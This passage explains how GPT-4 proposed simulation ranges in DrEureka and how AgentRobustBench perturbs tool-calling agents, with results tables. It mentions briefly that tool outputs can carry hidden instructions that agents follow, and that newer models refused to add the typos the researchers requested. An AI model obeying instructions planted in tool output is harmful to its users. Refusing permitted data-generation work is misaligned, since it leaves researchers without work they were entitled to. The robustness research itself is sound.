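The table follows six of the 13 parameters from the preset ranges to one of GPT-4's proposals.

| Parameter | Preset range | Limits after the sweep | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift of the center of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
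| Motor strength (factor) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Push (change in speed) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

Most of the narrowing of the ranges for the center of mass, pushes and gravity came from the sweep, but the sweep did not narrow the friction range. GPT-4's output described its friction range as covering surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. But if friction were drawn uniformly from that range, 89% of the simulated surfaces would have friction above 1, an even larger share than for the humanoid of Huang and colleagues. The same proposal randomized all 13 parameters, although the prompt included a warning that more randomization makes learning harder.

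### How GPT-4's ranges compared with human ones

The team tested the policies on a 5-meter indoor track. All rows except the first use the same reward function, written by GPT-4.

| Ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Set by people, with their own reward function | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Set by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4, average of 16 proposals | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4, best of 16 proposals | 1.83 | 5.00 |
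| No randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Full limits from the sweep | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random ranges within those limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4, given only the preset ranges | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, given no limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The team could identify the best proposal only by testing all 16 on the robot, so the average is a fairer measure than the best result. With the same reward function, the robot was on average 23% faster with GPT-4's proposals than with the human ranges, but it covered slightly less distance. The people who set the human ranges had designed them for a different reward function.

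When GPT-4 chose ranges without the sweep's limits, 15 of 16 policies moved so violently that they were dangerous, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. Random ranges within the limits did much worse than GPT-4's, so the sweep alone wasn't enough. Two search methods, including BayRn, tested policies on the real robot between rounds and reached 1.28 and 1.46 m/s within the same limits. They took 20 and 10 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka.

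On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The GPT-4 policies turned it by 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the policy trained with the human design. But they dropped the cube after 16 seconds on average, while the human-design policy never dropped it.

The sweep changes one parameter at a time, so GPT-4 has to propose ranges without data on which combinations are too hard. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so a current one might propose better ranges from the same prompt. It would still lack measurements of the floors where the robot will run.

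### When the agent is a language model

Language models can also write the variations themselves when the environment consists of text. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models that answer requests by calling tools, such as a function that looks up a bank balance. Starting from 199 tasks, they created 22 types of perturbation in four groups.

The table shows how the strength of each group was set. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the original and perturbed tasks, in percentage points. Both gap columns are for 3-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, one on clean examples and the other on perturbed ones.

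| Group | Strength | Gap, clean training | Gap, perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 2 to 4 typos, or a rewording | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Distractor tools | one tool with a duplicate name, or several similar tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading names and descriptions | fixed rules for renaming and relabeling | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Failing tools | a fixed error message after the first call in every task | 31.5 | 23.1 |

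Zhou and colleagues linked each failure type to a bug report from real agent software or to published research, though the match was loose for four types. A bug report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens or how severe it is. The researchers made the first call fail in every task so that all models faced the same test, not because real tools fail that often. Recovery depended heavily on the strength of the failure, with the rate falling from 47.7% to 14.6% when a timeout could recur up to three times instead of once.

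The perturbed training used an existing recipe but replaced its clean examples with 3,905 perturbed ones, which covered the first three groups but included no failing tools. Accuracy on the original tasks hardly changed. With failing tools, failures fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194. The agent gave up less often (240 times instead of 380) but made more wrong calls (462 instead of 428).

Zhou and colleagues see the smaller gap for failing tools as a sign that perturbed training taught the agent to keep trying. But part of the gain comes from avoiding harm done by clean training. Before this reinforcement learning, the same 3-billion-parameter model had a gap of 23.7 points for failing tools, about the same as after perturbed training. Its accuracy with failing tools was 37%, which fell to 32% after clean training and rose to 41% after perturbed training.

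Another experiment measured how much it helps to train on the failure itself. Training on noisy text and distractor tools raised accuracy with misleading names and descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading names and descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. In this test, robustness carried over only partly to failures missing from training.

### What people still specify

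Designers who use generators or language models don't have to type in a long list of ranges, but they still have to specify some things by hand. In DrEureka, people wrote the list of 13 parameters, the preset ranges for the sweep and the success criterion. The prompts for other tasks contained more expert knowledge. For the cube task, Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 that the real cube weighed 46 grams. For a task where the robot walks on a yoga ball, they told GPT-4 that the simulated ball was rigid while the real one was soft and bouncy.

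That simulator could not model a soft ball, whatever ranges were chosen. The robot still stayed on the real ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, tethered to a person who could support it if it fell. So training can sometimes succeed even when the simulator lacks a feature of the real task, but nobody could have known before the test that it would here.

The wording of a prompt can also exclude the case that motivated it. Zhou and colleagues justified adding typos by citing a bug report in which a user's misspelled name ended up in a call to a nonexistent tool. But they told the language model not to change proper nouns or technical terms, so a model that followed the instruction would never produce that error. The model didn't always follow it, and in one case they checked, it had misspelled the names of a patient and a doctor. They had to use an older model because newer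 ones tended to correct the typos or refuse to add them.

The uncertainty set also depends on the rules for what counts as valid or correct. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The perturbation adds a tool with an abbreviated name and makes it the only correct choice, although the request hasn't changed and the original tool for capitals is still listed. An agent that calls the original tool is marked as failing, even though the call might well have worked. Training on such cases could teach the agent to follow the benchmark's labeling rule instead of preparing it for a real failure.

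A generator's vocabulary, the set of elements it can use, is the hardest limit to notice because it gives an auditor no number to question. The mazes of Mead and colleagues contain walls, a door, a key and a goal, so their generator can't produce a moving obstacle however long it trains. For the delivery robot, a generator with pallets and shelves but no wet floors excludes wet floors just as a friction range that goes no lower than 0.4 does.

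A designer can check the vocabulary by collecting reports of past incidents and trying to express each one as an input to the generator. While collecting bug reports, Zhou and colleagues found eight kinds of failure that their 22 types don't cover. The eight include tools that report success without doing anything, tools that return outdated data, and tool outputs with hidden instructions that the agent then follows. Four of the eight could be added by editing the training examples, but the other four need a system that runs the tools.
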